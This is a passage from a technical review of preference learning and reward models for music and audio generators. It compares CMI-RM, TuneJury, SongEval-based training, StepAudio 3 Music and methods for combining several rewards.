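Training keeps the existing networks fixed and adjusts only the later parts, about 30 million parameters. Each score has its own Bradley–Terry loss, based on the annotators' answers to the question about that quality, and the total loss is the average of the two. Suppose a listener finds the piano piece more musical but thinks the electronic track fits "upbeat workout music" better. With a single score, the first choice would raise the piano piece's score relative to the electronic track's, and the second would lower it. CMI-RM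 can raise the musicality score of the piano piece and the adherence score of the electronic track.

Some of the training data are ratings from 1 to 5 instead of comparisons. For these, the model converts a score s into a predicted rating:

rating = 2 tanh(a × s + b) + 3

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so the rating stays between 1 and 5. At the starting values of a = 0.2 and b = 0, a score of 0 becomes a rating of 3 and a score of 5 becomes about 4.5. Training first used about 110,000 pairs labelled by another AI model, then 6,647 examples judged by people.

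The two scores share all the earlier processing and have a rank correlation of about 0.85 across clips, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation. But this overlap is about what we would expect from their annotators' answers. If the margins on the two qualities follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the chance that both favour the same clip is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. To match the annotators' 82%, ρ must be about 0.85. CMI-RM therefore seems to have learned the overlap from its labels rather than added to it, and a new network trained on the same labels would probably show the same overlap.

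CMI-RM normally scores a clip from its first two minutes. Ma and colleagues also tested it on the first ten seconds alone, and on successive ten-second pieces whose scores they averaged. For clips of one to two minutes from Music Arena, the site where visitors compare music generators, accuracy was 64.2% with the first ten seconds, 75.7% with the average and 81.1% with the normal method. Averaging can't detect how one part of a song leads to another, so most of the improvement came from using more of the music. The remaining five points may reflect the song's structure. On clips longer than two minutes, however, averaging did as well as the normal method.

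### VisionReward: a weighted checklist

*VisionReward* takes a more transparent approach. Its developers had people answer a checklist about images and videos, and trained a model that handles both pictures and text to give the same answers. The reward is a weighted sum of those answers. Three invented questions for the prompt "a red bicycle against a brick wall" show how it works:

| Question | Weight | Image A | Image B |
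|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image show everything in the prompt? | 1.2 | Yes | No |
| Are the objects correctly formed? | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| Is the lighting attractive? | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 1.5 | 1.1 |

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, image A leads by 0.4, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a 60% chance of winning. The lighting question has no effect because both images have the same answer. The developers find the weights by logistic regression on pairs that people have compared. This method adjusts the weights until the predicted chances match people's choices as closely as possible:

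P(A beats B) = σ( w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … )

where a₁ and b₁ are the answers to the first question for the two images. A weight of 1.2 means that changing the answer from no to yes multiplies the odds of winning by e^1.2, or about 3.3, if all the other answers stay the same.

Unlike CMI-RM, this design lets a developer see why an image scored badly and change a weight without retraining the network. Because the checklist answers and the overall choices are collected separately, the importance of each question comes from what people chose rather than what they said mattered.

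This simplicity has drawbacks. With a fixed weight, blur affects the score in the same way whether it is a fault in a product photograph or an intended effect in a dreamlike one, unless the question mentions the prompt. The weights are also unreliable when certain answers usually go together. If images with well-formed objects nearly always have attractive lighting, the regression can move weight from one question to the other with little change in its predictions, so a small weight doesn't prove that people ignore that quality.

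*VisionReward* reports that its model predicts preferences between videos 17.2% better than VideoScore, an earlier model that also gives separate scores for several qualities. The result therefore doesn't show that separate scores beat a single one.

Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, doubt that checklists will transfer easily to music. It is unclear whether an audio model should answer questions such as "does the melody contain a note outside the expected scale?" or whether each question needs its own formula. Experts would also have to write the questions and revise them as generators changed. A generator trained on the total score might also learn to satisfy the checklist without making more creative music. This last objection applies to any reward model, but a checklist makes it easier to see which items the generator has learned to satisfy.

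### Do separate scores predict choices better?

Ma and colleagues also assembled CMI-RewardBench, a set of tests for music reward models. It includes overall votes from Music Arena, with ties removed, and the musicality choices in CMI-Pref. Kim and colleagues tested TuneJury, their single-score reward model, on the same pairs.

| Model | Uses the prompt | Music Arena (1,340 votes) | CMI-Pref musicality (500 pairs) |
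|---|---|---|---|
| CMI-RM | Yes | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| SongEval's model | No | 73.9% | 72.4% |
| TuneJury | Yes | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Audiobox usefulness | No | 67.8% | 71.4% |
| Audiobox production quality | No | 67.5% | 73.8% |
| Audiobox enjoyment | No | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| Audiobox complexity | No | 58.7% | 59.0% |

The sampling error is about 2.4 percentage points for Music Arena and about 4 for CMI-Pref, so the top three models are nearly tied on Music Arena. CMI-RM's lead on CMI-Pref is larger, but it had trained on other pairs from that dataset, labelled by the same group of annotators under the same instructions. The SongEval model matched CMI-RM on Music Arena without using the prompt.

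An axis's name doesn't reliably show what its score predicts. Audiobox's enjoyment score predicted the Music Arena votes less well than its scores for usefulness and production quality, even though enjoyment sounds closest to preference and was closest to overall quality in the human ratings. Tjandra and colleagues trained their predictors without generated audio, so enjoyment may transfer least well from real recordings to generated ones.

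Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose Google model since replaced by newer ones, was not specially trained to judge music. Its accuracy on Music Arena was 76.0% for instrumental music but only 62.5% for music with vocals. CMI-RM's accuracy was 74.1% for instrumental music and 72.4% for music with vocals.

Ma and colleagues fitted a regression to the Music Arena votes using the differences between CMI-RM's scores for the two clips. It gave musicality a weight of 1.23 and text adherence a weight of 0.20. Ignoring a small constant, a one-point lead in musicality alone gives a clip a 77% chance of winning, while a one-point lead in text adherence alone gives it a 55% chance.

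The size of this gap is uncertain because the scores are CMI-RM's predictions, not people's ratings. CMI-RM predicts annotators' musicality choices more accurately than their adherence choices (78% versus 74%). When two measures are closely correlated, a regression tends to give the noisier one too little weight and the other too much. Ma and colleagues also left out votes that both clips were bad, some of which may have come from users whose prompts both generators had ignored.

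The second score also did not make the predictions more accurate. The regression with both scores was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 73.4% for choosing the clip with the higher musicality score.

### TuneJury: one score for everything

Kim and colleagues built TuneJury to see how well a simpler model could do. Its small scoring network takes 2,048 numbers that describe the clip and the prompt. They trained it on 17,554 pairs from Music Arena, AIME, SongEval and MusicPrefs (another set of crowdsourced comparisons), and all the labels come from people.

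SongEval contains ratings instead of comparisons, so to build this dataset Kim and colleagues averaged each song's five ratings and paired songs whose averages differed by at least half a point. Averaging loses detail, because a song with a wonderful melody and a muddled structure can score the same as one that is average at both.

TuneJury picked the winner in 70.9% of 2,035 held-out pairs. Its accuracy was 90.8% on the SongEval pairs, which were chosen for their clear differences, and about 68% on the other three sources combined. The margin between two scores is a useful sign of confidence. TuneJury did no better than guessing on the tenth of pairs with the smallest margins, but was right 97% of the time on the tenth with the largest.

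TuneJury makes little use of the prompt. Removing it changed the predicted winner in only 169 of the 2,035 pairs. The version with the prompt was right in 89 of those and wrong in 80, a difference that could easily be chance. On another set of clips, TuneJury's score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings of musicality and 0.25 with their ratings of text adherence. Its training data partly explain this, because the MusicPrefs raters never saw the prompts and SongEval doesn't include any.

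Kim and colleagues tried, without success, to separate musicality and adherence in a single score that combines them. They used 913 clips that people had rated for both. They scored each clip with an empty prompt to get a score that should reflect only the music, then subtracted it from the normal score. The remainder should have tracked adherence, but its rank correlation with people's adherence ratings was −0.30 for clips from one source and 0.02 for clips from the other.

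The subtraction probably failed because nothing in the training encouraged the two parts to stay separate. The model learned to use the prompt only where it helped predict the winner, and the prompt could help in ways unrelated to adherence. For instance, its wording might indicate the genre, and therefore how much weight voters gave to clean sound.

Next, they trained a new small network directly on adherence ratings. When they trained it on clips from one source and tested it on the other, it failed to transfer, with correlations of 0.18 and −0.41. Training and testing on a mixture of both sources gave a correlation of 0.63. But clips with high adherence ratings also tended to have high musicality ratings (correlation 0.72), so a network could score well by recognising good music.

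To remove this shortcut, Kim and colleagues subtracted the part of each adherence rating that the musicality rating could predict:

remaining adherence = adherence rating − 0.667 × musicality rating − constant

A clip rated two points higher than another for musicality would thus need an adherence rating 1.33 points higher to have the same remainder. The network, trained to predict this remainder, reached a correlation of 0.44 on new clips. The numbers TuneJury takes as input therefore contain some information about adherence, even though its single score can't be split to show it. In a related test, performance was still rising when all the rated clips had been used, so more adherence ratings would probably help.

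Errors in the data may have worsened the network's result of 0.44. One of the two sources was MusicEval, whose adherence ratings Ma and colleagues left out of their benchmark because its audio files, file names and prompts didn't match properly. If the same mismatches affected this experiment, some clips were paired with the wrong prompt.

Comparing TuneJury with CMI-RM doesn't show how much the number of scores matters, because the two models also differ in their training data and in the networks that process the audio. A version of CMI-RM trained only on human judgements had an accuracy of 71.3% on Music Arena, about the same as TuneJury's 71.9%. When Kim and colleagues replaced the networks that feed TuneJury with the ones used in CMI-RM and kept the training data the same, TuneJury's accuracy on CMI-Pref rose from 73.8% to 76.8%. This was only one training run, but it suggests that much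 of CMI-RM's lead on CMI-Pref doesn't come from having two scores.

CMI-RM's second score didn't prevent its accuracy from falling when the generators changed. On 799 Music Arena votes from February and March 2026, TuneJury's accuracy fell to 54% and CMI-RM's to 56%. Several of the generators were new to TuneJury, and it consistently overrated one of them, ACE-Step. Kim and colleagues recovered about five points by adding a correction for each generator, fitted on 100 recent votes. The corrections didn't carry over to April's votes, where TuneJury was already right 64% of the time without them.

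### What separate scores explain, and what a list omits

A better reason for separate scores is that they help to explain a result. Wu and colleagues report that the average score of MiniMax's song generator rose from 6.37 in version 2.0 to 6.52 in version 2.5, and describe this as a leap. The rise came from the instrument score, which went from 6.67 to 7.79, while the average of the other six scores stayed at 6.31. A developer would want to know that, and might also want to check the instrument score, since no other generator in the comparison got above 7.18 on it.

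Separate scores are also useful when qualities conflict. In 18% of CMI-Pref votes, people chose different clips for musicality and adherence. A single score applies the same trade-off between the two for everyone. With two scores, someone making a film soundtrack could give more weight to adherence, and someone browsing for pleasure could give more to musicality. The benefit depends on how well the scores separate the two qualities, which is limited by the overlap in the ratings.

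Any fixed list of qualities also favours some kinds of music. Songs score higher on SongEval if they are memorable and have clearly separate sections, which suits a pop single better than background music for a dinner party. Yao and colleagues say that their ratings approximate the consensus of expert musicians, not personal taste. A listener with unusual taste therefore gains little from five such scores instead of one.

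Originality is missing from all these lists. Rossignol and colleagues define musical creativity as a combination of value, novelty and surprise, and most existing axes measure only value. In their account, novelty is how far a piece differs from existing music, while surprise is how far it departs from the expectations it sets up as it plays. A rater can't judge novelty from the clip alone, and may give full marks to a close copy of a song they have never heard. Raters also can't judge variety, because they hear one song at a time, so a generator that produced the same excellent melody for every prompt could do well on most of the axes.

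Adding an axis for each missing quality would again raise the problem that people may not rate similar qualities separately. Rossignol and colleagues cite an experiment in which 43 listeners' ratings of novelty and surprise in unfinished pieces were statistically indistinguishable. They argue that computed measures could separate the two in finished music, but have not yet tested these measures against human judgements.

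Asking people for their reasons is an easier way to find out which qualities a list omits. CMI-Pref's annotators wrote a short explanation of each choice, so a researcher could count the reasons that fit neither of its two questions.

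## Whose judgement the comparisons carry

Much of what audio researchers call preference learning involves no human comparisons. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, reviewed about 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio. The 500 were mostly papers whose text contained certain keywords, and 157 of them applied preference learning to other fields, so the resulting 6% isn't the share of audio papers that use the method. The search dates from March 2025, before most of the song generators discussed below.

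Half of the 30 papers are about recognising emotion, mostly in speech. Eleven describe modern systems that learn by reinforcement learning, DPO or a related method. Their training signals came from these sources:

| Source of the training signal | Systems |
|---|---|
| Automatic measures only, such as a speech recogniser's error rate | 3 |
| Pairs whose winner follows from a rule | 4 |
| Human labels combined with automatic or rule-made ones | 2 |
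| Human labels only | 2 |

Four of the eleven used human labels. MusicRL trained on people's choices between two pieces of audio, and the other three used ratings or yes-or-no judgements of single outputs.

Herremans and Roy also use the term broadly. One of their examples of aligning music with human preferences is Text2midi-InferAlign, which searches for pieces that score well on computed measures of harmony and fit to the prompt. Its main result is a 29.4% improvement in a text–audio similarity score. This may well be useful, but it doesn't require anyone to compare two pieces of music. A generator can learn only the differences recorded in its labels, so it matters who or what chose the preferred piece in each pair.

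### Kinds of judge

| Who or what picks the winner | What the choices can teach | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users | What people like when they want the music for themselves | The reasons, and the tastes of people who don't vote |
| Paid raters | Whichever quality the instructions name | What the raters would choose to play at home |
| Experts | Details of harmony, structure and performance | How ordinary listeners would choose |
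| Automatic metrics | One defined property, for any number of clips | Anything outside the formula or the ratings behind it |
| AI models that process audio | Criteria that a developer can put into words | Fine musical differences |

The difference between users and raters already complicated the results of MusicRL. Human and automatic judges are also hard to separate, because many metrics are networks trained on human ratings. SongEval's model, for example, learned from the ratings of 16 people with musical training. When that model labels a pair of songs, the label indirectly reflects those people's judgement, even though none of them heard the songs.

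Choosing the better output by rule costs even less, and Broukhim and colleagues describe three kinds of rule. ReaLchords, a system that accompanies melodies, treats a melody with its original chords as better than the same melody with chords from another piece. SpeechAlign treats speech built from a real recording as better than speech built from a model's own output. Emo-DPO treats a sentence spoken with the requested emotion as better than the same sentence spoken with a different emotion.

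Each rule captures only one contrast. Emo-DPO's pairs can train a generator to sound sad on request, but they don't indicate which of two sad readings is more moving. Random chords also sometimes suit a melody, and when they clash badly, the comparison is too easy for the generator to learn much from it.

In SpeechAlign, training on 50,000 pairs worked as well as training on 250,000. Broukhim and colleagues suggest from this that quality matters more than quantity above about 50,000 pairs. But this was a single experiment on speech, and it used pairs made by a rule rather than by human choices, so it is weak evidence of how many human choices a music generator needs.

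### Sound effects and speech

For sound effects, comparisons usually rely on CLAP, a text–audio similarity score that works like MuLan but covers sound in general. In *Tango 2* (2024), Majumder, Hung and colleagues used CLAP to help build about 15,000 pairs from the output of an existing generator, Tango. Some losing clips came from repeated attempts at the same prompt, and others from altered prompts in which a sound was missing or the events were in a different order. After DPO on these pairs, Tango 2 did better than Tango on most automatic measures and in human ratings.

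The altered prompts supply information that the similarity score may lack. If the prompt is "a dog barks, then a car drives past", a clip with the car first contains all the right sounds and can score almost as well as a correct one. A pair made by swapping the events trains the generator to follow the order in the prompt.

*TangoFlux* repeats the process in rounds. In each round, the current model generates several clips per prompt, the clips with the highest and lowest CLAP scores form a pair, and DPO trains the model on those pairs. TangoFlux also did well in listening tests against other generators. Those tests are more informative than its CLAP score, which should rise after training on pairs chosen by CLAP score.

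Ma and colleagues measured how closely such scores follow human judgements of text adherence in music. On 250 pairs from CMI-Pref without a reference recording, the standard version of CLAP matched people's choice 62.4% of the time. A version trained on music reached 70.4%, and MuQ-MuLan, an open network similar to MuLan, reached 66.4%. These scores are therefore usable but noisy guides to adherence, and they aren't designed to detect hiss or a dull tune.

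In *SpeechJudge* (2025), Xueyao Zhang and colleagues describe a larger set of human choices, with 99,000 pairs of synthetic speech clips that people judged for intelligibility and naturalness. The best existing AI model in their test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched people's choices on naturalness less than 70% of the time. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the human choices reached 72.7%, and a model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 77.2%.

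Human labels helped here, even though judging whether speech sounds natural is a narrower task than judging which of two songs is better. A speech recogniser can check whether the words are right, but it can't directly measure whether a pause sounds human.

### Songs trained on SongEval's scores

Full songs are expensive to judge because someone has to listen to them. Liu, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *JAM*, avoided the cost by using SongEval's model as the judge. JAM is a small flow-matching generator that turns lyrics into songs of up to 3 minutes and 50 seconds, and its users can set the timing of every word. The preference training had three rounds, each with the same steps:

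1. Select between 13,000 and 20,000 sets of lyrics and reference styles from the training data.
2. Generate five songs for each.
3. Average SongEval's five scores for each song, and take the highest-scoring song as the winner and the lowest as the loser.
4. Discard pairs whose averages differ by less than 0.15.
5. Train the generator on the remaining pairs with DPO.

New songs in each round keep the pairs close to what the current model produces. The developers, rather than listeners, chose to give every quality the same weight by averaging the five scores.

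Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffRhythm+*, used a similar method for another song generator. SongEval can't score instrumental music, so they scored instrumental pieces with Audiobox and rescaled the results from 1–10 to 1–5. They required a gap of 0.4 between winner and loser, and a winner that scored above 3. The second condition excludes pairs of bad songs, where even the winner would be a poor example to learn from.

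They also tried real songs as the winners. The resulting model averaged 2.94 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.19 when the winners were generated songs, possibly because a real recording differs from a generated song in many ways that are irrelevant to quality. Two songs from the same generator differ in fewer ways, so more of the difference between them may be in what the score measures.

DPO raised DiffRhythm+'s average on this scale from 2.86 to 3.19, and the share of songs scoring at least 3 from 59.5% to 81.5%. But Chen and colleagues don't say who or what gave these scores. If SongEval did, the result mainly shows that the model learned to make songs that SongEval scores highly.

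### Circular evaluation

A song's score reflects both its quality and some error. Suppose the two vary independently and by equal amounts from song to song. Choosing the songs with the highest scores then favours errors that raise the score as much as it favours quality. If training favours high scores in the same way, only about half of the rise in the score is a rise in quality. A researcher who measures success with the same score will report the whole rise as an improvement.

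JAM's gains are smaller on measures that are less like the one used in training. The last column divides each change by the spread between songs before preference training.

| Measure | Before | After three rounds | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SongEval musicality | 3.09 | 4.29 | +2.3 |
| SongEval natural phrasing | 3.05 | 4.20 | +2.4 |
| Audiobox production quality | 7.59 | 8.06 | +0.9 |
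| Audiobox enjoyment | 7.00 | 7.42 | +0.8 |
| Similarity to the requested style | 0.747 | 0.759 | +0.1 |

The Audiobox gains are better evidence of improvement, because Audiobox learned from different raters. The share of wrong words in the singing also fell, from 16.7% to 15.1%, although SongEval has no axis for correct lyrics. But a statistical measure of distance from professional recordings improved from 0.148 to 0.122 in the first round, then worsened to 0.204 by the third. Liu and colleagues suggest that repeated training may have introduced artefacts or moved the songs away from natural audio.

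They also had eight musicians rate songs that JAM and four other generators made from ten sets of lyrics. The test didn't include the version of JAM from before its preference training, so it can't measure the effect of that training directly. But it allows an indirect check, because SongEval's model scored the same generators. If SongEval's scores were as reliable for JAM as for the others, a given lead in those scores should come with a similar lead in the musicians' ratings.

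| Quality | LeVo's lead over DiffRhythm: SongEval | LeVo's lead over DiffRhythm: musicians | JAM's lead over LeVo: SongEval | JAM's lead over LeVo: musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicality | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Clear structure | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Natural vocals | 0.86 | 1.02 | 0.89 | −0.11 |

LeVo and DiffRhythm are earlier song generators. On average, LeVo's lead over DiffRhythm was 88% as large in the musicians' ratings as in SongEval's scores, but JAM's lead over LeVo was only 24% as large. We would expect this if much of JAM's gain existed only in SongEval's scores. The test is small, though, and its definition of natural vocals differs from SongEval's, which concerns breathing and phrasing. The musicians still rated JAM highest of the five for enjoyment, musicality and structure, so the training may well have helped, but by much less than SongEval's scores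 suggest.

*DiffRhythm+* contains a similar warning about Audiobox. Thirty listeners, half of them music experts, gave a larger generator called YuE the highest ratings for musicality, audio quality and intelligibility. But Audiobox's enjoyment score was higher for the full-length version of DiffRhythm+ (7.44) than for real songs (7.16) or YuE (7.12). SongEval's musicality score gave a more believable order, with real songs at 3.82, YuE at 3.46 and DiffRhythm+ at 3.40.

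SongEval's scores can therefore still be useful for evaluating a generator trained on them. But JAM got 4.29 on the same score, well above what real songs received in Chen and colleagues' test. Although the two tests used different songs, a small generator that outscores professional music by this much has probably learned some of the score's errors.

Using a different metric only partly solves the problem. A second network trained on SongEval's ratings would make some different mistakes, but it would share any bias of the 16 raters. If they all preferred polished pop, both networks would give it higher scores.

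Metrics can also overlap because they share components. Ma and colleagues used their reward model, CMI-RM, to pick the best of ten clips from a small version of MusicGen. The clips' average text–audio similarity, measured with MuQ-MuLan, rose from 0.298 to 0.339. But CMI-RM processes its inputs with MuQ-MuLan's own networks, so the two measures aren't independent. Audiobox's enjoyment score also rose with each increase in the number of candidates, from one to three to ten, but preferences in the accompanying listening test didn't always rise.

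The clearest remedy is a blind test in which people compare songs the model made from the same prompts before and after preference training. Neither *JAM* nor *DiffRhythm+* reports such a test.

### A machine judge first, then people

Ma and colleagues found machine labels useful for the first stage of training a reward model. They used Qwen3-Omni, an open model that can process audio, to compare the clips in 129,545 pairs. They ran each comparison in both orders because the order affected the model's answers. On musicality, the model chose a designated clip from the pair 52% of the time when that clip came first and 59% when it came second. They kept the roughly 110,000 pairs for which the answers were the same in both orders.

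These answers, called pseudo-labels, are consistent but often wrong. Qwen3-Omni gave the same answer about 94% of the time when asked again, but on CMI-Pref's test pairs it matched people's choices on musicality only 60.4% of the time. A reward model trained on its labels matched them about 71% of the time. Discarding the order-dependent answers may explain part of the improvement. Training on many labels can also average out unsystematic errors, which is how a reward model can outperform individual human votes.

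Next, the researchers trained the model on human labels from CMI-Pref. They compared this with using the human labels alone:

| Training | Accuracy on musicality | Accuracy on text adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 71.0% | 71.8% |
| Human labels only | 75.0% | 69.3% |
| Machine labels, then human labels | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Softened machine labels, then human labels | 77.8% | 74.0% |

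With ordinary machine labels, the first stage barely improved results on musicality because the model became overconfident. During training on these labels, its loss on human choices could exceed 1.2, whereas a model that gave every pair a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. The first stage helped more when the researchers stopped it early and lowered the target probability for each machine label from 100% to 90%, a technique called label smoothing.

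The test has only 500 pairs, so gains of three to five points could partly be chance. Other tests support the result. In a version that also used human ratings from MusicEval, the machine-labelled stage raised accuracy on Music Arena votes from 71.3% to 73.4% and the rank correlation with MusicEval's ratings from 0.50 to 0.83. Most of the benefit came from the first 64,000 machine labels. Labels from a second AI judge, Gemini, brought small, inconsistent gains.

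Training on human labels also made the model's choices more like people's and less like Qwen3-Omni's. After the first stage, its choices on musicality matched Qwen3-Omni's on 80.6% of the test pairs and people's on about 71%. After training on human labels, they matched Qwen3-Omni's on 63.7% and people's on about 78%. The 63.7% is only slightly above the roughly 56% agreement expected if the two models' errors were unrelated.

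Only about 3,500 human-labelled pairs were available for this second stage, compared with 110,000 labelled by the machine. A small set of human judgements can therefore correct a much larger set of machine ones, at least in a reward model. Qwen3-Omni also separated musicality from text adherence less well than people did, choosing the same clip for both in 91% of cases, compared with about 82% for people. Relying on its labels alone would therefore make separate scores for the two qualities less distinct.

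### StepAudio 3 Music: 2,000 pairs from experts

*StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes preference training with a small set of expert judgements. The system, which the Chinese company StepFun released in September 2026, generates songs up to five and a half minutes long. One model generates the music as a sequence of tokens, and a flow-matching model turns the tokens into sound. The system's basic training used more than 100 million songs.

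The preference data began with about 500 prompts chosen to cover a balanced range of requests. Feng and colleagues made four combinations of caption and lyrics from each prompt, and the model generated four candidates for each combination. This gave about 2,000 groups of four, or 8,000 pieces of audio. Music annotation experts ranked the candidates in each group, considering musicality, melody and harmony, adherence to the request, singing and sound quality.

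A ranking of four candidates contains six comparisons. Feng and colleagues kept only the pair with the largest difference in each group, which left about 2,000 pairs for DPO. This discards most of the experts' comparisons, but it also removes the closest ones, where their choices would be least reliable.

They then compared the model before and after DPO. The last column shows the best result among four commercial rivals on the same tests.

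| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SongBench musicality | 5.64 | 5.75 | 5.94 (Mureka V9) |
| SongBench average | 6.54 | 6.64 | 6.89 (Mureka V9) |
| Audiobox enjoyment | 7.63 | 7.71 | 7.68 (Suno V5) |
| Audiobox production quality | 8.27 | 8.39 | 8.30 (Suno V5.5) |
| Text–audio similarity | 0.416 | 0.447 | 0.444 (Suno V5.5) |

All five measures improved slightly, though the differences between leading systems are also small. On enjoyment, production quality and text–audio similarity, DPO moved the model from below the best competing system to above it.

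This comparison is less circular than JAM's because experts chose the pairs and automatic metrics measured the result. SongBench's musicality score helped select songs for an earlier training stage, which probably raised the model's SongBench scores in general. But the models before and after DPO had both been through that stage, so that selection doesn't explain the difference between them.

The gains also covered sound, music and adherence to the prompt, so a single preference label per pair was enough to improve several qualities at once. This would have been harder if the experts had regularly chosen candidates that were better in one quality but worse in another, or if the best candidate in each group had excelled in only one quality.

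The comparison had no human listeners, so it doesn't show whether anyone would notice a rise of 0.08 in Audiobox's enjoyment score. The main tests used one song per request, and the published averages have no margins of error. Feng and colleagues also had the tuned model write a plan of the chords and melody, and had a language model edit the plan before the music was generated. This step used no preference data and raised the SongBench average by another 0.08, nearly as much as the 0.10 from DPO.

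The experiment also doesn't show that the labels had to come from experts. Feng and colleagues could have tested this by building another 2,000 pairs from the same 8,000 candidates, using SongBench's scores or the choices of ordinary users. If those pairs had worked equally well, the benefit would have come from contrasting good and bad outputs of the same model rather than from expertise. The result does suggest that a capable generator can change measurably after training on a few thousand carefully chosen pairs, far fewer than MusicRL's 300,000 votes or the 50,000 pairs that Broukhim and colleagues treat as a threshold. Experiments with images offer better evidence on whether more pairs would have brought larger gains.

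Experts also influenced the design of the generator. Feng and colleagues compared several ways of turning music into tokens. Those with several tokens per moment scored better on metrics of how accurately they reproduced recordings, but the company's music experts found that models using them generated weaker music. The researchers therefore chose a single stream of tokens.

### What blind votes add

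The rankings of finished systems depend heavily on the judge. Feng and colleagues tested their model on Audiobox and SongBench, and entered it in the Music Arena run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. This is not the Music Arena whose votes appear in CMI-RewardBench, but its visitors also compare two tracks without knowing which systems made them. The site first adjusts the tracks to a similar loudness, since people tend to prefer the louder of two clips. It converts the votes into Elo-like scores.

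StepAudio 3 Music scored 1105 and ranked fourth in a preliminary snapshot of the leaderboard for songs with vocals, behind entries from Suno and Mureka.

| System | Audiobox enjoyment | SongBench musicality | Blind votes, relative to StepAudio |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepAudio 3 Music | 7.71 (1st) | 5.75 (2nd) | – |
| Suno V5 | 7.68 (2nd) | 5.70 (3rd) | Behind |
| MiniMax Music 3 | 7.57 (3rd) | 5.56 (5th) | Behind |
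| Suno V5.5 | 7.56 (4th) | 5.59 (4th) | Ahead |
| Mureka V9 | 7.44 (5th) | 5.94 (1st) | Ahead |

The report's summary of the votes names Mureka and MiniMax without giving versions, so those rows assume that the leaderboard used comparable ones.

StepAudio scored highest on Audiobox's measures of enjoyment, usefulness and production quality, and Mureka V9 scored lowest on all three. On SongBench, Mureka V9 scored highest on all seven axes, and the blind votes support SongBench's result for Mureka. But the enjoyment and musicality scores in the table are both lower for Suno V5.5 than for the older Suno V5, while voters ranked V5.5 above StepAudio and V5 below it. Audiobox's usefulness and production quality scores were higher for V5.5 than for V5, but lower than for StepAudio. None of these scores gives the same order as the leaderboard.

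The metrics may still be right about sound and composition. Feng and colleagues supplied the lyrics for their tests, but each system in the arena writes its own, so a voter may prefer Suno V5.5's song for its words, which neither metric scores separately. The prompts also differ, and close leaderboard positions can change as more votes arrive.

Blind votes are most valuable as a test the developer hasn't trained on. They lose some of that value if developers start building preference data from the same site's votes, because the generator would then learn the tastes of the people who will judge it. Feng and colleagues report that they did not adapt their system to the arena's prompts. Their results include only the final model, so the votes can't show what the 2,000 expert pairs contributed. Entering the versions from before and after DPO as two systems would measure that contribution, using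 listeners who had no part in the training.

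## Ways to train on several rewards at once

The experts who ranked StepAudio's songs weighed the different qualities in their heads. A developer with separate scores for sound, lyrics and musicality must weigh them explicitly, because each training step can change the generator's parameters in only one direction. The simplest method is to train on a weighted sum of the rewards.

### Rewards on different scales

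Suppose a developer gives equal weights to a predicted quality score and a text–audio similarity score. Among clips for the same prompt, the standard deviation is 0.5 for quality and 0.05 for similarity. A clip that is one standard deviation above average in quality and two below average in similarity gains 0.5 and loses 0.1, so training makes it more likely. A difference of one standard deviation in quality counts ten times as much as the same difference in similarity, despite the equal weights. Rescaling a score to between 0 and 1, as in MusicRL, only partly fixes this, because a reward's influence depends on how much it varies between clips.

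*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates the size of this effect for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO generates a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average total reward from each output's total, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. This result, the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that output. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training.

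This happened when they trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. One model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it avoided difficult Japanese words by leaving the text in English. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, preferred this model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time.

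They fix this by normalising each reward separately before adding them up. Two uncorrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original scales. With this change, the same translation model improved slightly on both rewards, and the judge preferred it 69% of the time. *Decomposer* (2026), which describes a model that turns written notes into programs, gives the same warning about rewards that vary a lot.

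*GDPO* (2026) also normalises each reward separately, and points out that this also gives a clip more credit for winning on two rewards than for winning on one. Suppose a generator makes two clips for a prompt, and each of two rewards is either 0 or 1. If one clip wins on both rewards, the totals are 2 and 0. If it wins on one and ties at 0 on the other, the totals are 1 and 0. Normalising the totals gives +1 and −1 in both cases. Normalising each reward first and then adding them gives +2 and −2 in the first case and +1 and −1 in the second.

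Normalising each reward separately can exaggerate trivial differences. If all the clips for a prompt have nearly the same sound quality, dividing by the tiny standard deviation of their quality scores makes those differences count as much as large differences in text adherence. Equal influence is also only one choice of weights, and a developer may have good reasons to prefer another.

### The Pareto front

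Even when every reward has the same scale, a weighted sum can never select some balanced outputs. Consider three clips, each with scores from 0 to 1:

| Clip | Acoustic quality | Text adherence | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean but ignores the prompt | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Noisy but fits the prompt | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
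| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the weights add up to 1, the balanced clip's total is always 0.45. The larger weight is at least 0.5, so one of the other clips always scores higher. Yet many listeners would choose the balanced clip over one that is unbearably noisy or ignores their request.

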